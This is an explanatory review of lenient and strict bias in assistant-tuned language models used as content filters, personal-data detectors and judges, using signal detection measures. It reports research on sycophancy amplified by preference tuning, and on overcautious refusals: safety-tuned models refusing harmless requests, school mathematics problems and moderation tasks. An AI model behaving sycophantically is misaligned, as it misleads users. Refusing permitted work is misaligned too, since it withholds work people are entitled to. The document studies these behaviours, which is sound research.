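# Permissive bias in assistant-tuned models used as safety classifiers and judges

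## What permissive bias is and how to measure it

Permissive bias is an automated classifier's systematic tendency not to flag what it is meant to catch. The classifiers discussed here are large language models (LLMs) that companies have trained into chat assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude. Because these assistants follow almost any written instruction, developers also use them to classify text, for example by asking whether a comment is hateful or whether another model's answer is correct. Training a model to be helpful and agreeable may also make it too lenient in these judgments.

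The opposite tendency, strict bias, also causes problems. Hu (2026) points out in *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark for LLM content moderators, that over-flagging silences users and overwhelms human reviewers, while missing harmful content defeats the purpose of moderation.

Discussions of leniency often conflate three questions: whether the model misses faults, whether it does so because of a bias against flagging or because it cannot tell faults from harmless material, and whether assistant training caused the bias. Counting errors answers only the first question. The second requires a little statistics, and the third requires a controlled comparison.

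### From base model to assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. The resulting base model continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Assistant tuning is all the later training that turns a base model into a chat assistant.

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe the full training sequence for an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. They also released the training data and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from every stage. The 7-billion-parameter "Think" model first went through instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learned to imitate about 2.27 million example responses.

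The Olmo team then did preference tuning with direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes two responses to the same prompt and adjusts the model to make the better one relatively more likely. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate reward model to people's choices between responses and then trains the assistant to score well on it. For each of 200,000 prompts, the Olmo team used a response from a large model (Qwen 3 32B) as the preferred one and a response from a much smaller model in the same family (Qwen 3 0.6B) as the rejected one, without human choices. A final stage of reinforcement learning used roughly 100,000 prompts, with rewards from programs that check answers and from a language model acting as judge.

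These stages included safety tuning, which teaches a model to refuse or handle harmful requests. Three safety datasets supplied about 4% of the instruction-tuning examples and about 6% of the preference-tuning prompts. "Assistant training" therefore covers several kinds of training, and the mix differs between developers. For example, preference tuning can use human preferences or the gap between a strong and a weak sibling model, and there is no obvious reason why the two methods should produce equally lenient models.

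The base model is also an imperfect baseline, because the Olmo team deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in the last phases of its training to prepare it for later training. Comparing it with its tuned descendants therefore probably captures most, but not all, of the effect of assistant-style data.

### Three jobs, and how a label comes out

The first job is content filtering. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides this into prompt classification, which checks what a user has typed, and response classification, which checks what a chatbot has produced. Some operators use an ordinary chat model for filtering, and others use a guard model, which is a language model trained further solely to label content safe or unsafe. The second job is finding personal data, such as names, addresses or account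 numbers, in text that someone wants to share or store. The third is judging, in which a prompted model (an LLM judge) grades or labels another model's output. Part of Olmo 3's reward in reinforcement learning came from an LLM judge, and a lenient judge used this way would pass its leniency on to the model being trained.

"Fault" will serve as the common word for whatever the classifier should flag: harmful content, personal data or a wrong answer.

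There are two usual ways to get a label out of a language model. The simpler is to read the word it generates. *SEALGuard* (2025), a guard model for Southeast Asian languages, works like this: its first generated token is "safe" or "unsafe", and that token is the decision. The alternative is to read the scores behind the word. Before producing a token, a model assigns a raw score to every token in its vocabulary. Liu and colleagues describe how to turn the scores of the two label tokens into a probability. If s₁ is the score of "unsafe" and s₂ the score of "safe", then

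P(unsafe) = exp(s₁) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)]

and the operator flags the item when P(unsafe) passes some threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 this gives the same answer as taking the likelier of the two words. A classifier that returns only a word therefore has a threshold as well, though nobody chose it.

Both methods can go wrong. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two failures. A model may start a sentence ("I believe the answer is...") where the evaluator expected a bare label, or it may produce a token that looks like a label but is an ordinary word, such as the "A" in "A good answer would be". Zhang, Hangya and Fraser (2025), in *LLM Sensitivity Challenges in Abusive Language Detection*, take the first token as the label and exclude items where it is not a valid one. This is reasonable, but if a model declines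 to discuss the nastiest posts, those posts are left out of the error count.

### Counting errors

Every labelled item falls into one of four cells, which together make up the confusion matrix:

| | Model flags it | Model does not flag it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Item is a fault** | hit | miss |
| **Item is faultless** | false alarm | correct rejection |

The miss rate is misses divided by all faults. The hit rate is one minus the miss rate. The false-alarm rate is false alarms divided by all faultless items. None of these rates depends on prevalence, the share of items that are faults, because each is calculated from a single row of the table.

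Two further measures summarise which way a model errs. Hu uses an error-direction score, the false-alarm rate minus the miss rate. It runs from −1 for a model that flags nothing to +1 for one that flags everything. Zhang and colleagues use prediction bias, which compares counts:

prediction bias = (number flagged − number of true faults) / number of true faults

A value of 0.5 means the model flagged 50% more items than it should have, and a negative value means it flagged too few. The metric was introduced because F1, a standard score that combines precision (the share of assigned labels that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases found), can fail to show that a model favors one label. For example, given five abusive and five non-abusive posts, one model might call all ten non-abusive, while another correctly labels three of the non-abusive posts and four of the abusive ones.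 Both score 67% on F1 for the non-abusive class, although the first never flags anything.

Prediction bias has a weakness of its own, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge: it ignores whether the individual labels are correct. Missed faults and false alarms cancel. Writing p for prevalence, a little algebra gives

prediction bias = false-alarm rate × (1 − p)/p − miss rate

On a balanced set, where p is one half, this equals the error-direction score. When faults are rare in the set, the factor (1 − p)/p is large, so a small false-alarm rate can offset many misses.

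### Reluctance or inability

None of these measures separates a model that cannot recognise faults from one that can but seldom flags them. Signal detection theory does, or at least comes close. Psychologists developed it to study how people make perceptual decisions under uncertainty. It treats each item as producing some amount of evidence, and the observer reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Faults tend to produce more evidence than faultless items, but the two distributions overlap. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) puts the standard definitions, the sensitivity d′ is the distance between the two distributions in units of their spread, and the criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to their midpoint. The formulas are

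d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.6) is about 0.25 and z(0.02) is about −2.05. A d′ of zero means the classifier does no better than chance. A positive c means reluctance to flag and a negative c means eagerness. Permissive bias, in these terms, is a matter of c.

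Consider an invented set of 1,000 items, of which 50 are faults, and two classifiers that each miss 20 of the 50.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faults caught, of 50 | 30 | 30 |
| False alarms, of 950 | 380 | 19 |
| Miss rate | 40% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 40% | 2% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0.51 | 2.31 |
| Criterion c | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Error-direction score | 0.00 | −0.38 |
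| Prediction bias | +720% | −2% |
| Accuracy | 60.0% | 96.1% |

Classifier A has no bias in either direction, but it misses faults because it can barely tell them from everything else. Classifier B separates the two well and misses faults because its threshold is high. Moving B's threshold to the neutral point would catch about 44 of the 50 faults, with about 118 false alarms. Catching 44 with A would produce around 710 false alarms. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) draws the same distinction for models answering factual questions: poor discrimination calls for better training data or a better architecture, whereas good discrimination with a badly placed threshold calls only for recalibration.

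Prediction bias is nearly useless on these numbers. B flags 49 items and there are 50 faults, so it looks almost unbiased, but 19 of its flags are false alarms and it misses 20 faults. On a balanced set, the same classifier would show a prediction bias of −38%.

Accuracy is a worse measure. It separates A from B, but only because of the 950 faultless items, since the two treat the faults identically. A classifier that flags nothing would score 95.0%, about one point below B, despite having no ability to detect faults. Lowering B's threshold to the neutral point would cut its miss rate from 40% to 12%, yet its accuracy would fall from 96.1% to about 87.6%. B's accuracy would peak at 96.5%, with c at about 1.28, where it would miss roughly 27 of the 50 faults. When faults are rare, accuracy therefore favours classifiers that are reluctant to flag items. Hu samples roughly equal numbers of harmful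 and benign items partly for this reason, and partly because a benchmark made only of harmful items rewards a model for flagging everything.

A positive c may therefore be what the operator wants when faults are rare or false alarms do serious harm. It is a problem when the high threshold is unintended, or when an evaluator mistakes it for an inability to detect faults.

The function z is infinite at 0 and 1, so a classifier with no false alarms would have an infinite d′. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) uses the usual correction, which adds 0.5 to each count of flagged items and 1 to each total. With this correction, no false alarms in 950 items becomes a rate of about 0.0005.

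The formulas also assume that the evidence for faults and for faultless items has the same spread, which seems to be false for language models. Cacioli measured a ratio of spreads that equals 1 when the assumption holds, and found 0.77 to 0.87 for a base model and 0.52 to 0.63 for two instruction-tuned ones. With unequal spreads, moving the threshold alone changes the computed d′, so a pure change of criterion can look partly like a change of ability. Cacioli's task was factual question answering, not moderation, but a ratio that differs between base and tuned models makes it risky to compare the two from a single hit rate and false-alarm rate. Where label probabilities are available, it is better to compute how often a randomly chosen fault gets a higher score than a randomly chosen faultless item (the area under the ROC curve, or AUC) and derive d′ from that, which requires no threshold.

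### The polarity problem

Language models may also have habits about particular answer words. Suppose a model leans toward "yes" whatever the question. The consequences depend on which word does the flagging:

| Question | Word that flags a fault | Effect of a "yes" habit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is this text harmful? | yes | strict |
| Does this contain personal data? | yes | strict |
| Is this text safe? | no | lenient |
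| Is this answer correct? | no | lenient |

The same habit therefore makes a model strict as a filter and lenient as a judge. On this account, an agreeable assistant need not be permissive on both kinds of question, and leniency on one is not evidence of leniency on the other.

In survey research, acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five assistant-tuned models for it, using nearly 38,000 question variations drawn from legal texts, and instead found a bias toward "no" in English. Turning a neutral two-option question into a yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model. "No" also became more frequent in four of the five models when the question was "Do you disagree that...?", where "no" signals agreement. So the bias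 was toward the word "no" rather than toward disagreement. A model with this bias flags too many clauses when asked "Is this clause valid?" and too few when asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Braun found no consistent pattern in German or Polish. The bias toward "no" isn't universal in English either, since *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports a strong "yes" bias in some models and a strong "no" bias in others.

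Reversing the question reveals a yes-no bias but does not fully explain it. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, notes that the verdict, the answer word and the printed position of the options all coincide in a yes/no question. Huang varied them independently across moral dilemmas, using ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families in 23 configurations, and measured the bias from each on a scale from −1 to +1. Every configuration showed at least one of the three biases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest apparent yes-no bias, −0.91, which split into −0.70 for the word "no" and −0.21 for position, with almost nothing left over. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had an apparent bias of only −0.08, but it also had a bias of +0.42 toward the affirmative verdict itself, which appeared only when neutral labels such as A and B replaced "yes"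 and "no". Moral dilemmas differ from moderation, and the sizes may not transfer, but any yes/no label has the same ambiguity.

Asking the question both ways gives an estimate of how much the wording affects the judge's verdicts. Suppose a judge, shown a set of wrong answers, replies "yes" to "Is this correct?" 60% of the time and "yes" to "Is this wrong?" 70% of the time. It flags 40% of them under the first wording and 70% under the second. The average, 55%, is a better estimate of how often the judge considers the answers wrong, and the 30-point gap reflects the wording.

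### What would show that assistant training is the cause

A chat model has a permissive bias if its c is high on a moderation task and stays high when the question is reversed. Assistant tuning may not have caused the bias, since the base model might have had the same leaning, or a stronger one. Comparing different assistants does not isolate the effect of tuning either. Flan-T5 and LLaMA 2-Chat, two of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, differ in size, architecture and pretraining data as well as in how their developers tuned them.

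To show that assistant tuning causes permissive bias, a study must at least test the same model before and after tuning, on the same items and with the same prompt, and find a shift in c. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) is a useful example of this design. It compared six base models with their tuned versions, though on a different task, deciding whether German texts came from a human or an AI.

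The prompt needs the most care because it strongly affects c. Assistants normally receive their input in a chat template, which uses special markers to separate the user's turn from the model's, but base models do not. Laubrock therefore gave both versions an identical plain-text prompt and marked any comparison between a plain prompt and a chat template as confounded. When Laubrock changed the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%, c moved by 1.19 on average, and swapping the order of the two answer options moved it by 0.78, while d′ changed by around 0.15 in each case. One base model, OLMo 2, answered "AI" for 89% of short chat messages with the options in one order and for none of them in the other. Laubrock concludes that the criterion is a property of the model and prompt together.

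Gupta and Tanwisuth found much the same for refusals, counting a refused unsafe request as a hit. Across 13 models, the average c was 0.30 with system prompts (the operator's standing instructions) that stressed refusing and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering. Making the instructions more explicit steadily lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ stayed at about 2.4. A difference of 0.2 in c before and after tuning would therefore be hard to attribute to the tuning if the prompt had also changed. The drawback of the plain prompt is that nobody deploys an assistant that way. A second measurement with the chat template, reported separately, would show how the finished product behaves.

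The base model also has to be answering the question, because if it is about to write something else, its measured criterion is noise. Laubrock read answers from the probabilities of the two answer words, and excluded a condition from the inferential comparisons if a model put less than 30% of its probability on those words.

d′ should be reported with c, because tuning can change either. On the authorship task, tuning lowered d′ by 0.34 on average. A similar drop in a content filter could raise the miss rate without making the model more reluctant to flag content. If a study reported only misses, the increase would probably be described as leniency.

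Comparing checkpoints from intermediate training stages narrows the cause further. If c jumps between the base model and the instruction-tuned checkpoint and then stays the same, preference tuning did not cause the change. But each stage changes many things at once, so the strongest evidence comes from controlling the training data directly. Laubrock fine-tuned one base model several times on the same 20,000 conversations, varying only a small addition. Three conditions added about 2,000 authorship judgments with correct, stereotyped, or random labels, a fourth added an unrelated question in the same layout, and a fifth added nothing. Any difference between the resulting models must come from the addition or from chance, and three runs per condition give some idea of how much varies by chance. An equivalent experiment for permissive bias would keep the conversations fixed, vary the safety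 data or the preference data, and test whether c changes on faults that the training never mentioned.

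## Why assistant training might make a model more lenient, or stricter

Assistant tuning has several effects that could move a classifier's threshold in opposite directions. Training data full of harmless examples, rewards for agreement and a charitable reading of ambiguous text would each make a model more lenient. Safety tuning could make it stricter, either because alarming words trigger caution or because the model confuses harmful text with requests it should refuse. Overconfident probabilities and a preference for particular answer words could shift the threshold either way. Most of the evidence comes from tasks other than labelling, so it supports the existence of these mechanisms more than their effect on labels.

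### Mostly harmless training labels

Instruction datasets can include ordinary classification tasks, such as deciding whether a comment is abusive. If most of the correct answers are "not abusive", the model can lower its training error by favoring that answer when it is unsure. Zhang and colleagues offered this explanation for why two instruction-tuned models, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, used the abusive label too rarely. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey by Google researchers, repeats it.

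Signal detection theory shows how large the effect could be. If faults and faultless items have equal spread, a classifier that maximises accuracy when a share p of items are faults puts its threshold at

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

Suppose a model with a d′ of 2 learns from data in which 10% of comments are abusive. Its c settles at about 1.10, where it misses 54% of abusive comments and flags 2% of the others. At the neutral threshold, both figures would be 16%. The model's threshold suits its training data but is too high wherever abuse is more common.

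Laubrock's experiment showed that stating a different prevalence in the prompt shifts the criterion c. It is less clear that the proportion of each label in instruction data has a similar effect. A direct test would vary the share of examples labeled abusive in otherwise identical training sets.

If this mechanism is right, the shift should appear at the instruction-tuned checkpoint and be largest on topics that the training data labelled. Learning to call comments harmless, for example, should not make a model particularly likely to miss phone numbers. The effect of changing the question from "Is this harmful?" to "Is this safe?" depends on what the model learned. A model that defaults to the verdict "harmless" would be lenient on both questions, while one that defaults to the answer "no" would be lenient on the first and strict on the second.

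### Rewarding agreement

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. Preference tuning is the main suspected cause, because the people who compare responses seem to like agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises a 2024 analysis by Sharma and colleagues, which found that raters in preference data from Anthropic were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. It also reports that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering.

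Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such a preference would change the tuned model. In an idealised version of RLHF, tuning multiplies the probability of each response by exp(β × reward), where β is the strength of the optimisation, and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Let p be the probability that the untuned model agrees with a user's false belief. Then

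change in probability of agreeing = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(β × reward) over agreeing and correcting responses, and Z is the average over all responses. Agreement grows if m₁ exceeds m₀. It grows most where the untuned model was undecided, since p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is one half and about 0.02 when p is 0.02. Under weak optimisation, only the average rewards matter. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can tip the balance even if correction earns more on average.

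Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They added a mistaken user belief to factual questions, generated 64 responses per prompt that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then sampled several responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Drawing more samples raised the rate of sycophantic answers on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and lowered it on the rest. A model tuned by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than the corresponding instruction-tuned model.

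This is good evidence for sycophancy, but every prompt in the experiment contained a user's opinion, and a typical moderation prompt contains none. A sycophantic model should label a comment leniently if the user calls it harmless and strictly if the user calls it hateful. Sycophancy would produce leniency under a neutral prompt only if it spread from agreeing with the user to approving whatever text the user supplies. That seems most likely for judges, because the answer under review resembles a claim that the model could endorse.

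*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites a finding that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own earlier output than when the user supplies it. A judge might therefore be more lenient when the conversation's layout makes the answer it is grading look like its own.

The source of the preferences should matter too. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, since that person may share the misconception. Olmo 3's preference tuning involved no human choices, so rater bias could enter only indirectly, through the models that wrote the responses. If this tuning made Olmo 3's labels as lenient as tuning on human choices does, raters' liking for agreement would be a poor explanation for the leniency.

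### Reading ambiguous text charitably

A helpful assistant has to give people the benefit of the doubt. Someone who asks how to kill a process on a computer wants to stop a program, and a model that treats the question as violent is of little use. When a model moderates content, the same habit might lead it to mistake a sarcastic insult for a compliment, or a veiled threat for a figure of speech.

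There is little direct evidence for this. The Google survey describes models that miss euphemistic or indirect harm, as a charitable reader would. But it also describes false alarms on benign statements that mention sensitive groups, which a charitable reader should avoid, and it attributes both errors to a reliance on surface cues. Errors in both directions suggest that the models are poor at telling harmful text from benign text, more than that they have a high threshold for calling text harmful. The survey also notes that the same model can label an implicitly abusive sentence harmful under one prompt template and neutral under another, so any charitable reading may depend on the prompt.

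*Unveiling the Capabilities of Large Language Models in Detecting Offensive Language* (2025) finds that models are often overconfident on texts where human annotators disagree, but a model can be overconfident that a text is offensive or that it is harmless. A clearer test would compare c on ambiguous and unambiguous items, before and after tuning. If charitable reading makes tuned models more lenient, c should rise on the ambiguous items and change very little on the rest, whichever way the evaluator asks the question. The models should be no more lenient about a plainly printed account number or a wrong sum, where there is nothing to interpret.

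### Reacting to dangerous-looking words

Safety tuning pairs harmful requests with refusals. These requests also contain harmless words, and the training doesn't directly show the model which part made the refusal correct. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help making a fake testimonial video. A model that learns to refuse it may also associate refusal with making videos, endorsing products or the phrase "Can you help me".

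They tested this by having GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request and keep the rest. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about getting documents from a cabinet legally. Before safety tuning, a version of Llama 3 with its refusals largely removed declined 3.6% of these harmless requests. After tuning on harmful requests alone, it declined all of them, and after tuning that mixed in ordinary harmless requests, it still declined 71%. Rewording the requests to resemble the originals less reduced that 71% to 45%. In a separate test on Llama 2, the harmless prompts that the tuned model refused had internal representations closer to those of the stripped requests than did the prompts it answered.

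The tuning also made the model refuse requests that did not look dangerous. With about 22,000 ordinary harmless examples in the training mix, the tuned Llama 3 model refused 96% of school mathematics problems, having refused none before. Commercial safety tuning is evidently less crude, since widely used assistants answer mathematics problems.

The closest evidence on labels, rather than refusals, comes from Help Net Security's summary of the survey, *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection*. It reports that RLHF-tuned models used as classifiers tend to flag harmless content that resembles unsafe content on the surface, and that studies of Llama 2 and GPT-4 found high false-alarm rates on prompts that merely touched on sensitive topics. Instruction-tuned models, it says, flag too little. This difference would fit a process in which lenient instruction data came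 first and strict safety tuning followed, but a comparison of different models cannot show that this is the cause.

If this mechanism affects labels, the model should flag more items that contain alarming words, whether or not they are harmful, but should be no better at catching harmful text that avoids such words. The decision criterion, c, should fall overall. Sensitivity, d′, should also fall on a test set whose harmless items resemble its harmful ones. Reversing the question should make no difference, and the effect should weaken on topics that safety data does not cover, such as postal addresses.

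Training a model to read requests charitably can apparently make it both more lenient and better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Xue and colleagues' remedy trains a model to answer harmless requests that look suspicious, replacing the 22,000 ordinary examples with 248 built from the stripped requests. Refusals on a benchmark of harmless but suspicious-looking requests fell from 99.9% to 59.2%, while the share of harmful requests the model failed to refuse in another benchmark rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. If refusals are counted as flags, c rose from about −2.6 to −0.8, a large move toward leniency, and d′ rose from about −0.8 to 1.2, a large improvement in discrimination.

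### Confusing harmful text with a request to refuse

A model asked to classify a bomb threat has to recognize that the threat is harmful but the classification task is acceptable. Safety tuning may make the model confuse the two judgments, because harmful text in the training examples is nearly always part of a request that the model should refuse. If so, the model might label as harmful anything it would refuse to write, or refuse to give a label at all.

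Research on how refusal works inside models offers a way to check. As *Minionese* (2026) recounts, Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that removing a single direction from a model's internal activity suppresses its refusals and that adding it induces them. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that this direction does not represent harmfulness, although researchers had often assumed it did.

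The researchers examined the model's internal state at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the chat template that follows it. The informative cases were harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the instruction, the internal states for accepted harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests, but by the end of the template they resembled those for other accepted requests. The model therefore seems to encode harmfulness first and whether to refuse a few tokens later. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 would mean identical directions and 0 unrelated ones.

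Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show that the two directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, where "Certainly" meant harmful and "No" meant harmless. For a request to make a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". Their slides show that adding the refusal direction also produced "No" for a request to make a bomb.

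In the bomb example, a stronger push toward refusal gave a more lenient label. "No" is a way to refuse a request, and here it also meant "harmless". The researchers' LessWrong post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, explains that the refusal direction mostly elicits words that express refusal. It adds that if the prompt does not insist on "No" or "Certainly", the model may decline to answer, or may still answer with something like "no". A refusal habit could therefore make a content filter stricter or more lenient, or keep it from giving a label, depending on how the prompt is worded.

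The separation also suggests that a model can recognise harm and still be lenient. Retraining models to accept harmful instructions had little effect on their internal representation of harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues classified prompts directly from that representation in Qwen2 and reached 75% accuracy on harmful requests disguised by persuasive arguments, compared with 17.8% for the guard model Llama Guard 3. However, they studied only tuned models, so their results do not show which stage of training produced the separation.

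*Risk and Refusal* (2026) also treats recognising harm and refusing as separable. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) gives evidence against this. It trained a simple classifier on a model's internal states to separate harmless prompts from malicious ones, and the classifier grouped wrongly refused prompts with the malicious ones. This suggests that the model mistakes those prompts for harmful ones. The two results may be compatible, because Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness clearly encoded at only one of the token positions they examined, and a classifier that reads another position could detect refusal instead.

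Refusals to help with moderation work are well documented. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hate speech without the hatred, and they refused between 3% and 32% of the time. In *LLM-based Semantic Augmentation for Harmful Content Detection* (2025), a plain request to clean up and explain the text of hateful memes so that a classifier could use it often led to an apology.

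How an evaluator counts a model's refusals to label content can decide whether the model looks lenient. Suppose a model is given 100 harmful posts, flags 60, passes 20 and refuses to label 20. Its miss rate is 25% if the evaluator drops the refusals, 20% if the evaluator counts them as flags, and 40% if the evaluator counts them as passes.

### Habits about answer words

Early evidence suggested that chat models say "yes" too often. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave models a 50-item personality questionnaire with answers on a five-point scale. Such questionnaires contain opposed items, such as "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted". They reversed the scores on the negatively worded items, so that a consistent respondent would average about the same on positive and negative items. They defined agree bias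 as the difference between the two averages. A respondent who fully agreed with every item would score 4.

The average score for about a million human respondents was close to zero. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 each scored 1.5, which was significantly out of line with the human distribution. GPT-4 scored 0.6, which was higher than 89% of people but not significantly out of line with the distribution.

Braun found the opposite bias in newer models, which favored "no" in English. The two studies differ in their models, questions and answer formats, so they don't show that the bias reversed over time, but they do show that assistant tuning doesn't always produce agreement. In Braun's results, the bias's effect on errors also varied by model. When a neutral question became a yes/no question, correct "no" answers from Mistral Small rose by 181% and wrong ones by 49%. For Gemma 2, the increases were 117%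 and 330%.

Neither study compared models before and after tuning. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) offers some evidence on the cause. The study gave four chat models everyday dilemmas, asking about both an action and its opposite. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the bias toward "no" ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 percentage points, compared with 4.6 in people. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the chat-tuned version of Llama 3.1 showed the bias and the pretrained version did not. Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned to predict human choices in psychology experiments, did not show it either. These results compare a model with and without chat tuning, but they cover only one model family and concern moral advice.

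*The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026) attributes the effect to the form of the question, not to a change in moral judgement. It summarises the effect as P = σ((θ ± m)/s), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, θ can be read as the model's leaning on the case, m is its susceptibility to framing, and s sets how decisively it answers. Changing the frame reverses the answer only if θ lies between −m and m. A habit of favouring one word should therefore matter most on borderline items, which are also where a charitable reading would affect the answer. Reversing the question distinguishes the two, because the verdicts of a model that favours "no" will then lean the other way, while those of a charitable model will not.

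### Overconfident probabilities

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but instruction tuning and RLHF make their calibration worse even when accuracy improves.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute overconfidence in these models to what they call preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer one response to another, preference tuning may push the model to favour it far more than 70% of the time. The same thing happens with multiple-choice answers, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is right. In four models tuned with DPO or RLHF, the average gap between confidence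 and accuracy was 14% to 20%. The researchers chose these models because they were poorly calibrated. They found that Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B was decently calibrated, so preference tuning does not always cause this problem.

Overconfidence need not make a classifier more lenient or stricter, but it does make leniency from another source harder to correct. Suppose tuning multiplies the log-odds of every label by five. An item with P(unsafe) of 0.7 rises to 0.986 and one with 0.3 falls to 0.014. Every item stays on its side of 0.5, so no label changes at that threshold. But an operator who wanted to catch everything that used to score above 0.3 would have to lower the threshold to 0.014, and lowering it to 0.2 would achieve little. Repeated sampling would not help much either, because the model would flag the second item in about 1 run in 70 instead of 3 in 10.

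If tuning only stretched the log-odds, the operator could undo it with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant. Xiao and colleagues found that this reduced the gap from 14% to 6% in Vicuna 7B, but only from 20% to 11% in a version of Llama 3.1, so the distortion is probably not uniform. Operators also have little published information about calibration when choosing a model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports of nine recent model families, including Olmo 3, and none reported it.

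### What each mechanism predicts

In the table, reversing the question means asking "Is this safe?" instead of "Is this harmful?". A lean "stays" if it favours the same verdict under both wordings.

| Mechanism | Sign of the shift | Training stage responsible | Effect of reversing the question | Effect of changing the topic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly harmless training labels | Lenient | Instruction tuning | Stays if the model learned a verdict; flips if it learned the word "no" | Fades on topics that the training data did not label |
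| Rewarding agreement | Follows the user's opinion; lenient under neutral prompts only if the habit spreads to approving any text | Preference tuning | Stays | Little change; largest where the model is unsure |
| Charitable reading | Lenient, on ambiguous items only | Unclear; possibly training against needless refusals | Stays | Disappears where there is nothing to interpret, as with account numbers |
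| Dangerous-looking words | Strict, on items with alarming vocabulary | Safety tuning | Stays | Fades on topics outside the safety data |
| Confusing harm with refusal | Strict if the model flags what it would refuse; otherwise missing labels or a lean toward "no" | Safety tuning | Strictness and missing labels stay; a lean toward "no" flips | Limited to content that the model would refuse to produce |
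| Habits about answer words | Lenient or strict, depending on which word flags a fault | Unclear; one comparison points to chat tuning | Flips | Same direction on every topic; largest on borderline items |
| Overconfident probabilities | None at a threshold of 0.5; makes other biases harder to correct | Mainly preference tuning | No change | Similar on every topic |

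## Experiments that compare models with different training

Most studies of moderation or judging compare finished models from different developers, and few test the same model before and after tuning. Those few find that some models become much more lenient after tuning, but much of the change could be due to differences in the prompts or to a base model that was barely doing the task.

### Instruction tuning and RLHF on abusive language

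Zhang and colleagues ran the best-known comparison. Flan-T5 (3 billion parameters) and OPT-IML (1.3 billion) had instruction tuning without RLHF, while LLaMA 2-Chat (7 billion) and GPT-3.5 had both. The researchers did not test a base model. The table gives each model's prediction bias for the abusive label, in percent, on four English datasets of online posts and comments:

| | Civil Comments (8% abusive) | HASOC-2019 (25%) | OLID (28%) | HatEval (43%) | Mean | Mean without Civil Comments |
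| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flan-T5 | −32 | −24 | −38 | 0 | −24 | −21 |
| OPT-IML | +112 | −60 | −47 | −52 | −12 | −53 |
| LLaMA 2-Chat | +508 | +2 | +29 | +15 | +139 | +16 |
| GPT-3.5 | +86 | +7 | +5 | −16 | +21 | −1 |

On average, the instruction-tuned models flagged too few sentences as abusive, and the RLHF models flagged too many. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the safety part of RLHF teaches a model to label any suspicious sentence as abusive.

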